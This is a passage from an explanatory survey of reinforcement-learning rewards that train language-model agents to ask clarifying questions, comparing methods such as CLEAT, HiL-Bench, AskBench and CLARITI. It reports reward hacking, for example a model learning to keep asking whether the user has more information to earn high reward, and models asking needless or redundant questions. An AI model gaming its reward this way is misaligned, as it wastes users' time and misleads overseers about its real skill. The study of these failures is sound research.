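Every request in these tests lacked at least one detail, so a model that always asked something would have looked sensible. The tests can't show whether the trained models would have asked questions even when a request was complete.

The *CLEAT* experiments did include complete requests. Huang and colleagues used plain GRPO as a baseline for their method, which also estimates the value of each question. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B and averaged its results over three runs. One of their tests, IN3, contains vague and complete instructions, and the model is right if it asks about the vague ones and proceeds with the complete ones. Another, AskMind, consists of problems with missing information.

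| Test | What the score measures | Untrained | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Learning preferences, searching and recommending | 26.7% | 42.3% |
| IN3, judgment | Asking only when the instruction is vague | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| IN3, recovery | Missing details resolved, weighted by importance | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| AskMind, accuracy | Correct final answers | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| AskMind, coverage | Tasks with every missing point resolved | 24.2% | 24.0% |

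GRPO clearly improved the model's travel planning but barely changed how well it recognised vague instructions or resolved missing details. The travel result is also weaker evidence for outcome reward than it looks, because that environment awards points for drawing out a preference and searching correctly as well as for the final recommendation.

A lack of partial credit doesn't explain the other results. Huang and colleagues describe a training score for IN3 and AskMind that gives credit for each requirement the model fulfils as well as for a correct answer. But they mention no penalty for needless questions, so a model that asked about every instruction might lose nothing in training and still do badly on judgment.

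The model was large enough to learn the distinction. When the researchers trained it to imitate example conversations, its judgment on IN3 rose to 77.5%. Their adaptations of ACT and CollabLLM, two other methods that learn from the results of conversations, reached only 66.1% and 67.9%.

On one AskMind problem, the GRPO-trained model assumed a missing number instead of asking for it, and so solved the wrong problem. The task was to find an odd whole number *t* between 0 and 23 such that *t* + 2 is the inverse of *t* modulo some number, meaning that their product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by that number. The request left out this number, the modulus. The correct modulus was 23, which gives *t* = 17, since 17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1.

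The number 23 is still in the request, as the upper limit for *t*. An agent that guessed 23 would have earned the same credit for its answer as one that asked, so this problem might well fail a strict necessity check. If many training problems had similar clues, guessing would often have worked, and the weak results would reflect the tasks as much as the reward.

Using a larger model made little difference. With the 8-billion-parameter version, GRPO raised accuracy on AskMind from 45.2% to 47.8%, but coverage only from 26.4% to 27.0%. The model seems to have become better at solving problems with missing information, but not much better at getting that information. With a 1.7-billion-parameter version, both scores fell.

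In a further test, Huang and colleagues used a separate model, which they didn't train, to list up to six facts that might be missing. The agent chose either to ask about one of them or to proceed. With this list, GRPO raised the agent's judgment score on IN3 from 66.2% before training to 70.0%, and its recovery from 55.1% to 58.5%. The gains are small, but they fit the idea that GRPO had too few useful questions to reinforce. With the list, the agent could learn that asking helped without first having to think of a question itself.

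### Which question earned the reward?

An outcome reward arrives once, at the end, even if the agent asked five questions along the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty for a medical agent that gathers findings before it recommends an action. Its outcome-only reward is

$$R = U - c\,n$$

where *U* is the value of the final action for the patient, *n* is the number of requests for information and *c* is the cost of each. Nothing in this formula tells the model which request changed the decision, which one was irrelevant, or whether the action succeeded in spite of poor evidence.

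In the pit-stop task, an agent might ask for the threshold, the preferred file format and the reason for the request, and then return the right count. All three questions receive the same positive advantage. The agent should eventually ask the useless ones less often, because they also appear in failed rollouts, but this takes many rollouts.

A model may also stop after one question. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model must work out which object a person means, and some cases take two or three questions. Before training, it asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the shopping cart, rather than clarifying questions.

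With GRPO, the model kept asking questions in every training run, but in one run it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.940 for the best method in the study, so someone who watched only the reward could have missed the change. Averaged over the GRPO runs, the model both asked the right number of questions and answered correctly in 66% of the cases that needed two questions and 25% of those that needed three.

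Qian, Liu and colleagues (*UserRL*, 2025) studied how best to spread a reward over a conversation. They built eight environments with simulated users, including the travel planner in the *CLEAT* comparison and a game in which the agent guesses what the user is thinking of. The environments award points during the conversation as well as at the end. The researchers trained models on five of the environments, with eight rollouts per task, and kept three for testing.

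They first found that training collapsed when each step of the conversation received only the points it earned directly. In the guessing game, a question earns nothing by itself, even if it rules out half the possibilities and makes the correct guess possible. Training worked when every step received equal credit for the result, as in ordinary GRPO.

They also compared two ways of scoring the whole conversation. One adds up the points. The other discounts points that come later:

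$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

Here *r<sub>j</sub>* is the number of points earned at step *j* of *T*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* were 0.9, a point would be worth 0.81 at the third step and 0.59 at the sixth. An agent that asks the decisive question early therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same result slowly, although no points are deducted for asking a question.

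With equal credit for every step, the discounted score gave a higher average over all eight environments, 0.527 instead of 0.466 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.565 instead of 0.508 for the 8-billion-parameter one. More elaborate ways of dividing the credit did no better than dividing it equally. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score for the whole conversation matters more than how the credit is divided, and they suggest that simple formulas can't distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one.

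Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained these models on example conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Without this step, reinforcement learning levelled off early at a lower score, perhaps because the first rollouts contained few useful exchanges to reinforce.

The environment most like an underspecified task, where the agent asks about a vague request, was one of three held out for testing. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.74 there, on a cumulative scale. It scored 1.81 after training with the discounted score and 1.72 after training with the simple sum. On travel planning, which was part of the training, the model improved from 0.14 to 0.51 with the discounted score. Practice at drawing out travel preferences evidently did little to help the model clarify other requests.

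### When an outcome reward is enough

To learn what to ask, a model mainly needs some useful questions in its early rollouts. Builders can easily check for these by running the untrained model on the training tasks and counting its useful questions. If it hardly ever asks, they can start with example conversations, as Qian and colleagues did, or prescribe a number of questions, as M R and colleagues did. Larger groups of rollouts also help, but if a model naturally asks in 2% of rollouts, about half of the groups will contain no question even with 32 rollouts per group.

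Asking must also succeed much more often than guessing. A task that just meets the two HiL-Bench limits, with a pass rate of 5% without answers and about 90% with them, gives asking an advantage of roughly 85 percentage points. If agents can guess correctly half the time, the advantage is at most 50 points. If a task has several gaps, the reward should give credit for each one the agent closes. Otherwise, the first good questions will often earn no reward.

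Teaching a model whether to ask requires more. The model has to make that decision during training, so that some rollouts in a group ask and others don't. The training set also has to include fully specified tasks, because if every task is underspecified, an outcome reward gives the model no reason to proceed without asking. On the fully specified tasks, the reward has to disfavor needless questions, through a small penalty or a rule like the one Zhang and colleagues used for ties.

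## What changes when the questions themselves are rewarded?

A question reward gives a model credit for asking a useful question, whether or not the task succeeds. In the published experiments, models trained this way usually found more of the missing information and solved more tasks. Some also learned to ask questions that earned the reward without helping the user.

Builders reward the questions themselves mainly because models rarely ask at first and because the final result gives little indication of which question helped. Huang and colleagues faced both problems with their expert writing tasks. To judge a question by its result, they would have had to grade a text of more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) against an incomplete reference.

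Another reason to reward the questions directly can be the computation needed to score them by their results. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to write questions on behalf of a coding agent. To score one set of questions by its result, they would have had to run the agent for up to 30 steps, and the trainer compares several sets on every task.

### Rewarding each gap the agent finds

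Elfeki and colleagues sum up an agent's asking in HiL-Bench with a score called Ask-F1. It combines precision, *P*, the share of questions on target, with recall, *R*, the share of gaps found:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. In a task with five gaps, an agent that asks one exact question about each has an Ask-F1 of 100%. An agent that asks fifty questions and finds four of the gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 44%.

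Ask-F1 is a single number for the whole rollout, so training on it directly would again leave the model without a sign of which question helped. Elfeki and colleagues therefore train on a sum of simpler parts. A question that hits a gap earns 0.3. A question that misses, or repeats one about a gap already resolved, costs 0.1. At the end, the agent also receives the share of gaps it found:

$$\text{reward} = 0.3 \times \text{hits} - 0.1 \times \text{misses} + \frac{\text{gaps found}}{\text{all gaps}}$$

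For a task with five gaps, the two measures compare as follows:

| What the agent asks | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| 4 questions, 4 gaps found | 89% | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 5 questions, 5 gaps found | 100% | 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 |
| 9 questions, 5 gaps found | 71% | 1.5 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1 |
| 50 questions, 4 gaps found | 14.5% | 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6 |

Ask-F1 and the training reward are both highest for the agent that asks only the necessary questions, and both penalize the one that asks fifty. But if an agent has found four of the five gaps and needs five more questions to find the last one, asking them lowers its Ask-F1 from 89% to 71% and raises its training reward from 2.0 to 2.1.

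The size of the two step rewards explains this. If the next question has a chance *p* of hitting a gap, the step reward alone makes it worth asking when

$$0.3p - 0.1(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 25\%$$

In a five-gap task, a newly found gap also adds 0.2 to the final share. A hit is then worth 0.5, and the condition becomes

$$0.5p - 0.1(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

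A repeated question counts as a miss, so every hit finds a new gap and the lower threshold applies. The agent gains from asking even if it expects to waste nearly five questions for each useful one. Elfeki and colleagues gave hits more weight than misses to encourage models that rarely ask questions to try asking. A busy colleague might want fewer wasted questions for each useful one.

Neither part of the reward depends on whether the agent passes the task. An agent could ask five exact questions, ignore the answers, submit an empty query and still receive 2.5. Elfeki and colleagues instead rely on the design of their tasks, which no agent can pass without resolving every gap. An agent that finds more gaps should therefore pass more often, as long as it still knows how to use the answers.

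The researchers tested this with the open model Qwen3-32B. They trained it separately on database and software tasks, using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing in each domain. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Precision, recall and the pass rate rose on the test tasks in both domains, and part of the gain carried over to the other domain. The researchers show the size of the gains only in a chart, and with 30 test tasks, one extra pass adds 3.3 percentage points. They also didn't train a copy of the model on task success alone, so the experiment can't show how much better the question reward worked than an outcome reward would have.

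The simulated user's mistakes also introduce errors into this reward. The simulated user rejects about 9% of relevant questions, and in training the agent loses 0.1 for each of these when it should have earned 0.3 or more. The agent also loses 0.1 when it asks about a real problem that the annotators overlooked.

### Adding the right answer to the reward

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, also keep a list of what is missing, but they reward the correct answer as well. Their benchmark, AskBench, starts from questions with known answers, such as medical cases and mathematics problems. A language model removes or blurs details and lists what it took out. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A second model acts as the user and assigns the rewards:

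| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | +1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on problems with missing information from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model resolved every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. GPT-4.1 was right 49.5% of the time but resolved every detail in only 11.8% of cases, so it must often have guessed or managed without the details.

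Some of the gain in accuracy probably has nothing to do with asking. The same training raised accuracy on the complete medical questions, where there was nothing to ask about, from 65.3% to 93.6%. That is almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is surprising for a model with 7 billion parameters. One possible explanation is that the test overlaps with the medical exam questions Zhao and colleagues used for training. The increase in resolved details is better evidence that the model learned to ask.

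The model also began to ask when it didn't need to. Before training, it carried out every complete instruction in IN3, the test with vague and complete instructions, without asking a question. After training, it did so only 62.5% of the time, though the published percentages suggest that the test had as few as eight complete instructions. The change makes sense because an answer before the last turn loses 2 points even if it is correct, and every problem in this training had something missing.

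The formula also gives full credit for asking again about a detail the user has already supplied. The share of problems with at least one redundant question rose from 0.3% to 3.0%. It reached 14.1% in a version of the model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to correct users' false claims.

Researchers have also started rewarding other kinds of agent for asking questions. SpeakRL (2026) trains conversational models to balance speaking with acting. Ramrakhya and colleagues (2025) train simulated household robots to ask about ambiguous instructions, using rewards generated by a language model. With these rewards, builders don't have to list the gaps in each task, but the agent will also learn any errors the language model makes about which questions are useful.

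### Rewarding any answer that draws on hidden text

Huang and colleagues don't need a list of gaps for their writing tasks. They number the sentences of the hidden text, which contains the expert's procedure and the requirements for the output. After each question, the simulated user identifies the sentences it would use in its answer, and the question earns

$$r(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer uses at least one hidden sentence} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

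Qwen2.5-7B was trained to ask up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the final text from the conversation, so the training could affect only the questions. Qwen's average reward was close to zero for the first ten training steps, then rose steeply until about step 35 and settled between 0.7 and 0.8.

The finished texts met 50% of the requirements when the original model asked the questions, and 65% when the model trained with reinforcement learning did. Supervised training, in which the model imitated invented conversations, lowered the score to 46%. Reinforcement learning helped more in the humanities, where the score rose from 45% to 71%, than in technology, where it rose from 48% to 53%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the humanities tasks were more open-ended and so left more to ask about.

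They also asked three people with graduate-level backgrounds to compare 30 pairs of outputs. These annotators preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of cases and those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 20%. However, they were told to favour questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session over questions that clarify details, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was better at finding missing facts.

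A precise question and a broad one both earn a reward of 1 if the answer touches any part of the hidden text, and there is no penalty for asking five questions about the same sentence. For example, the trained model asked about the Year 2 mathematics plan how it could create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to the pupils' engagement during each class. A good answer would probably draw on the teacher's hidden requirement for activities at different levels. But the teacher would have to do much of the planning to answer it, and the question doesn't cover which sections the plan should have.

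### Rewarding questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues began by studying which questions to reward. They sorted the information in bug reports from real software projects into six categories, such as error messages and steps to reproduce the fault. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the reports with one to three categories missing. A coding agent solved 43.8% of the issues when given the complete reports and 23.7% when given the rewritten ones.

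To learn which omissions mattered most, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the agent's success from the categories that each of 700 rewritten reports still contained. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each category contributes to the prediction, averaged over every possible order of adding the categories. Information about the error had the largest value, but its confidence interval overlapped with the others, so the researchers treat the ranking as a tendency. The table shows the weights they derived from it and the share of questions that GPT-5 and the trained model later devoted to each category.

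| Category | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

A question about an important category is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually paste an error message but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared questions that could be answered from the complete report with questions that couldn't. The answerable ones were more often about something the user could see or do, such as a version number or the output of a command. When a model asked more questions about an issue,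 a smaller proportion were answerable, and the agent's success levelled off.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

$$\text{reward} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right)$$

The score *r*<sub>new</sub> is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the shortened report. The score *r*<sub>varied</sub> is the share that are neither generic nor near copies of other questions, and *r*<sub>answerable</sub> is the share that the complete report can answer. The score *r*<sub>relevant</sub> is the average weight of the categories the questions address. The program calculates the scores in this order and stops if a set of questions does badly on an early one. Otherwise, a model could earn a high score for answerability by asking about facts that the shortened report already states.

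The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 examples and then used GRPO on 1,000 other tasks. For the test, they took 250 shortened reports, let each model ask its questions once, and gave the answers to the same coding agent.

| Who asks the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| Trained without the answerability score | 2.5 | 24.4% |
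| Trained without the relevance score | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, trained with all four scores | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 were practically equal, differing by 1.2 percentage points, or three issues out of 250. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, and the answers to them recovered three-quarters of the success that the agent had lost to the missing information. For one issue, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked none.

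Training without the answerability score removed almost all of the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that questions users can't answer do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text. The pass rates support this more clearly than the measured share of answerable questions, which fell only from 37.3% to 34.1% without the score. The model that had only imitated examples reached 38.2% and still solved hardly more issues than an agent with no answers. It asked half as many questions as CLARITI, so the number of useful answers probably mattered as well as their share.

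The formula gives no credit for completeness. A model that asks only for the error message gets full marks for novelty, variety and answerability, and the highest possible relevance. If it adds a sensible question about the software version, its average relevance falls. If the agent needs both facts, the reward would favour the worse set of questions. CLARITI didn't end up asking only one question per issue, but this feature of the formula may help explain why it asked so few.

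Using the written report as a stand-in for the user's knowledge causes another error. If the reporter forgot to mention the Python version, a question about it counts as unanswerable, although nearly any programmer could look it up in seconds. The reward therefore discourages questions about things the user knows but did not write down.

### Rewarding information about the user's goal

A more general approach measures how much an answer reveals about what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, give the model a written description of the user's true goal, *G*, for scoring only. They calculate how probable the model finds this description given the conversation so far, *x*, and again after a question *Q* and its answer *A*. The reward is the increase in the logarithm of this probability, divided by the length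 of the description in tokens, *L*:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)}{L}$$

In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Before any question, the average log probability of the goal's tokens is −3.26.

| Question to the customer | Log probability afterwards | Reward |
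|---|---|---|
| Do you still want the grey leather sneakers in size 10? | −3.32 | −0.05 |
| Which payment method do you wish to use? | −2.62 | +0.65 |

The customer had already specified the shoes, so the confirmation added nothing and slightly lowered the probability. The question about payment produced the gift card number. A reward of 0.65 means that the model assigned each token of the goal about 1.9 times as much probability as before, on average. If the model asks nothing, the two probabilities are the same and the reward is zero. The model can learn not to ask pointless questions without a separate penalty, because they tend to score slightly below zero.

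Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that watches another agent work and decides after each action whether to ask the user a question. On τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service, the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, and each task took only 0.3 more steps on average. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter model in the same role, success was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0%. The trained model raised success by 1.4 percentage points on retail tasks, which it had trained on, and by 5.4 points on airline tasks, which it hadn't. The airline gain amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per agent, because there were only 50 airline tasks.

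Deng and colleagues also compared information gain with other rewards, though only for one agent. The agent's average success was 15.4% when it asked no questions and 17.8% when its questions were rewarded for information gain. When the reward was instead a language model's opinion of how good each question was, average success fell to 13.2%, lower than with no questions.

In the first attempts at this training, the simulated user was cooperative and answered vague questions by revealing the next part of its goal. The small model soon learned to keep asking whether the user had any more information to provide. These questions earned high rewards but didn't help in harder cases that called for a particular detail. Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter user, who answers such questions with "No, that's all." Training with *LHAW*'s general prompt could also teach a model to ask vague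 questions.

Even with a strict user, information gain doesn't depend on what the agent does with the answer, so an answer that comes too late to change the outcome can still earn a high reward. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, a passenger wanted a cabin upgrade within a $600 budget, but it wasn't clear whether the budget covered the whole trip. The agent's question resolved the ambiguity, but the agent had already booked the upgrade without the confirmation that the airline's rules required.

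### Comparing asking with not asking

An answer can also be informative and arrive in time without affecting the agent's decision. *CLEAT*, by Huang and colleagues, describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. If the agent asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about the user but nothing that helps it choose. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice.

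Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer any of eight airlines and equally likely to need the earlier or the later flight. The answer about the airline then provides log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of information, and the answer about the arrival time provides log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit.

| Question | Information | Chance of choosing the right flight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% |
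| Which airline do you prefer? | 3 bits | 50% |
| When do you have to arrive? | 1 bit | 100% |

A reward for information would favour the question about the airline, if the description of the user's goal includes that preference. *CLEAT* instead measures how much a question improves the result. The program stops at some point in a conversation and continues from there several times, always with the same simulated user and the same hidden goal. In some continuations it inserts a particular question. In the others, the agent simply carries on, and it may still ask something of its own accord. The value of the question is the difference in average score:

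$$\text{value}(q) = \text{average score after asking } q - \text{average score after proceeding}$$

At each point, the program usually runs five continuations: two in which the agent proceeds, two with a question that looks promising, and one with a different question. In the pit-stop task, the scores might come out like this:

| Continuation | Scores | Average | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
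| The agent proceeds | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | – |
| It asks for the threshold in seconds | 1 and 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| It asks for the file format | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent evidently guessed the threshold in one of the continuations without a question, so the program gives the question only half a point. Plain outcome rewards would give a question full credit for a success that might have happened anyway. Inserting questions also solves the problem of models that hardly ever ask, because some of the continuations always include a question.

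The −0.5 for the file format is probably due to chance, since that question is unlikely to make the count worse. Estimates from so few continuations are very noisy. If a question made no difference and the agent succeeded half the time, an estimate from two continuations of each kind would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Huang and colleagues therefore train a small network, the controller, on many of these estimates to predict a question's value from the conversation. During training, the controller suggests which questions to try. After training, it makes the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

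The agent learns from the actual scores, not from the controller's predictions. The advantage of a continuation with a question is its score minus the average score of continuations in which the agent proceeded without asking. Huang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so a tiny drop in score can't become a large penalty, as it can in GRPO.

*CLEAT* trained Qwen3-4B and compared its method with 13 others, including its own version of Deng and colleagues' information-gain reward. The table shows percentage scores averaged over three runs. The three service tests simulate customer service, and AskMind is the part of AskBench with missing information.

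| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Information gain | *CLEAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 63.7 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Retail service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.9 |
| AskMind, accuracy | 38.7 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |
| AskMind, every missing detail resolved | 24.2 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| IN3, missing details recovered | 54.3 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 67.6 |

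*CLEAT* had the highest average in all ten main comparisons, which included a test of how well the agent judges when to ask. Its lead was large in travel planning and negligible in telecom service, where results varied by two or three points from run to run. The trained model also beat an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family on seven of the ten, but it resolved every missing detail in only about a third of the AskMind problems.

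When the researchers removed the controller after training and let the agent choose its own questions, its travel score fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, so the agent had learned most of the skill itself. They also tried choosing the training questions by information gain instead of predicted value, and scores fell in all six tests of this method, by 0.8 to 11.7 points. The largest fall was in airline service, where this method did worse than choosing without any guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task itself.

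The value of a question also changes as the agent improves. The agent gains more from asking as it learns to interpret vague answers, and less as it gets better at working alone. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

The method has practical limits. The controller can choose only from up to six missing facts listed by a fixed model, and it puts each one into the same plain sentence template. The program also has to return to the same moment with the same user several times, which is easy in a simulation but nearly impossible with a real person.

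### The same questions under different rewards

Suppose the pit-stop task leaves out only the 25-second threshold. The user's hidden description also mentions that the count is for a team newsletter, which doesn't affect the right answer. The table applies five of the formulas to four possible questions. The AskBench values are for questions asked before the last turn.

| Question | HiL-Bench | AskBench | Hidden text | Information gain | *CLEAT* |
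|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below how many seconds is a stop quick? | +1.3 | +1.0 | 1 | Positive | Positive |
| What is the count for? | −0.1 | −0.8 | 1 | Positive | About 0 |
| Is there anything else I should know? | −0.1 | −0.8 | Probably 1 | Depends on how strict the user is | Depends on how strict the user is |
| The question about seconds again, after the answer | −0.1 | +1.0 | 1 | About 0 | About 0 |

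HiL-Bench's reward scores all four questions sensibly, but only because people listed the missing information in advance. *CLEAT* doesn't require such a list, but it will reward the vague question if the user replies with the threshold.

All five rewards would wrongly encourage asking if the threshold were in the documentation and the agent was bad at searching. The agent would fail whenever it proceeded alone and succeed whenever it asked, so even *CLEAT* would assign the question a high value. A builder could prevent this by setting a realistic penalty for using the user's time, since *CLEAT* subtracts such a penalty from the score if the task specifies one. But the agent would also have to discover during training that searching works, or a higher penalty would only teach it to guess.

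## Do agents learn to recognise missing information or only its surface signs?

Training makes agents ask more often, and their questions cover more of the missing information. The published tests don't show whether these agents recognise that information is missing or react to something that usually accompanies missing information in the training tasks. In most of the experiments, every training task lacked some information, so an agent could earn close to the full reward without learning to tell a complete request from an incomplete one.

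A surface cue is a feature of a request that often appears when information is missing but isn't the reason it is missing. Relying on such cues becomes a problem after training, because ordinary users don't word their requests the way task builders do. An agent that learned to ask whenever it reads "an appropriate color" would bother a user who is happy with any color. It would also overlook a missing threshold in a request that contains no such phrase.

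### Traces that builders leave

A surface cue arises when builders do something to the tasks with gaps that they don't do to other tasks.

| Surface cue | How it arises | What an agent that relies on it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stand-in phrase, such as "a specific shade" | A language model replaces the detail with vague or generic words | It asks about choices the user meant to leave open |
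| A damaged sentence | Deletion leaves an instruction with no point, such as keeping values "in their cells" | It misses gaps in well-written requests |
| A short request | Deletion removes text | It trusts long requests and questions brief ones |
| An empty slot in a familiar template | Builders remove the same kind of detail every time | It asks for that detail even if a file contains it |
| An ask tool | Builders add the tool only to tasks with gaps | It asks whenever it has the tool |
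| No complete tasks | Builders train only on edited tasks | It asks about everything |

Some of these features are also legitimate evidence. A request to book a flight normally gives a date, so a travel agent who sees none is right to consider asking. The missing date is merely a surface cue if the agent relies on it without checking whether the date is in the user's calendar.

Cues can be in the data as well as in the wording. In the bicycle task of Ambig-DS, only the ambiguous version has anonymous column names such as f_01, so an agent trained on both versions could learn to ask whenever it sees such names.

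### What a cue earns in training

Suppose half of the training tasks have a gap in the information they give. An agent scores 1 for success, loses 0.1 for asking, and scores 0 if it misses a gap. An agent that recognises every gap scores 0.9 on the tasks with gaps and 1 on the complete ones, an average of 0.95.

A second agent follows a cue that is right 95% of the time on each kind of task. It earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on the tasks with gaps. On the complete tasks it asks needlessly 5% of the time and earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. Its average is 0.925, compared with 0.90 for an agent that always asks.

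| Agent | Half the tasks have gaps | Every task has a gap | Half have gaps, but the cue never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every gap | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Follows the cue | 0.925 | 0.855 | 0.50 |
| Always asks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never asks | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

If every task has a gap, always asking earns exactly as much as perfect recognition, so the reward can't favour recognition. If half of the tasks have gaps, recognition earns more than always asking, but only 0.025 more than following the cue. The last column represents real requests that lack the traces left by the task builders. On these requests, the agent that follows the cue never asks, and its average reward falls to 0.50.

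A higher penalty for asking doesn't help against the cue. If *g* is the share of tasks with gaps, *c* the cost of asking and *a* the share of cases in which the cue is right, the cue falls short of perfect recognition by

$$(1-a)\,\bigl[\,g(1-c) + (1-g)\,c\,\bigr]$$

The agent loses 1 − *c*, the reward it would have earned by asking, each time it misses a gap, and *c* each time it asks a needless question. When *g* is one half, the bracket equals one half for any *c*, because a higher penalty reduces the loss from a missed gap by as much as it increases the loss from a needless question. A penalty therefore separates recognition from always asking, but not from relying on a good cue. To separate recognition from reliance on a cue, builders have to make the cue less accurate.

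Reinforcement learning may also have trouble correcting mistakes caused by relying on the cue. If an agent hardly ever asks when the cue is absent, tasks that are missing information but lack the cue will produce almost no successful questions to reinforce.

### Making cues unreliable

A partial remedy is to train on matched pairs, the complete and the underspecified version of the same task, with the ask tool available in both. The agent then can't use the tool's presence, the subject or the kind of task to decide whether to ask, since these are the same in both versions. But it can still use differences in wording. If the complete version of the pit-stop task always contains "shorter than 25 seconds" and the underspecified one always contains "quick", the agent can tell them apart by the word "quick" alone.

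Two more versions remove this clue. In one, the request uses the word "quick", but the notes on business rules define it. In the other, the request includes "shorter than 25 seconds", but the database has two duration columns, one for time in the pit lane and one for time at a standstill, and nothing indicates which the user means.

| Request | What the database and notes contain | Should the agent ask? | Would an agent that reacts to "quick" ask? |
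|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than 25 seconds | One duration column | No | No |
| Quick | One duration column, no definition | Yes | Yes |
| Quick | One duration column and a definition | No | Yes |
| Shorter than 25 seconds | Two unexplained duration columns | Yes | No |

Following the word "quick" now leads to the right choice in only two of the four cases. An agent that follows it scores 0.70 on average, below the 0.90 for always asking. Training would no longer favour following the cue, and the penalty for needless questions could then favour recognising missing information over always asking.

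The version with a definition is a decoy, because something seems to be missing but isn't. Builders can get a similar effect by also deleting details that don't affect the result or that the agent can find in a file. A short or clumsily worded request then no longer means that the agent should ask. *LHAW* already puts such edits in its benign class. Builders who keep only the tasks that need a question would throw away useful training material.

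Varying the edits also helps. Deletion makes a request shorter, while a contradiction makes it longer, so an agent trained on both can't rely on length. In *LHAW*, vague wording lowered success more than deletion did, perhaps because it encourages confident assumptions, though success rates don't directly show how often the agent noticed the gap. If that explanation is right, an agent trained only on deletions gets no practice with the more misleading kind of gap. An agent trained only on vague wording may treat every vague phrase as a reason to ask.

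These remedies require trial runs to confirm that an omission is harmless or that agents can find a definition. Builders also have to give each version of the pit-stop task its own threshold, or the agent may learn the answer from another version. Such changes are easy for a database query, because a program can recalculate the correct result, but harder for software with tests written for one particular behaviour.

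### What HiL-Bench's transfer results show

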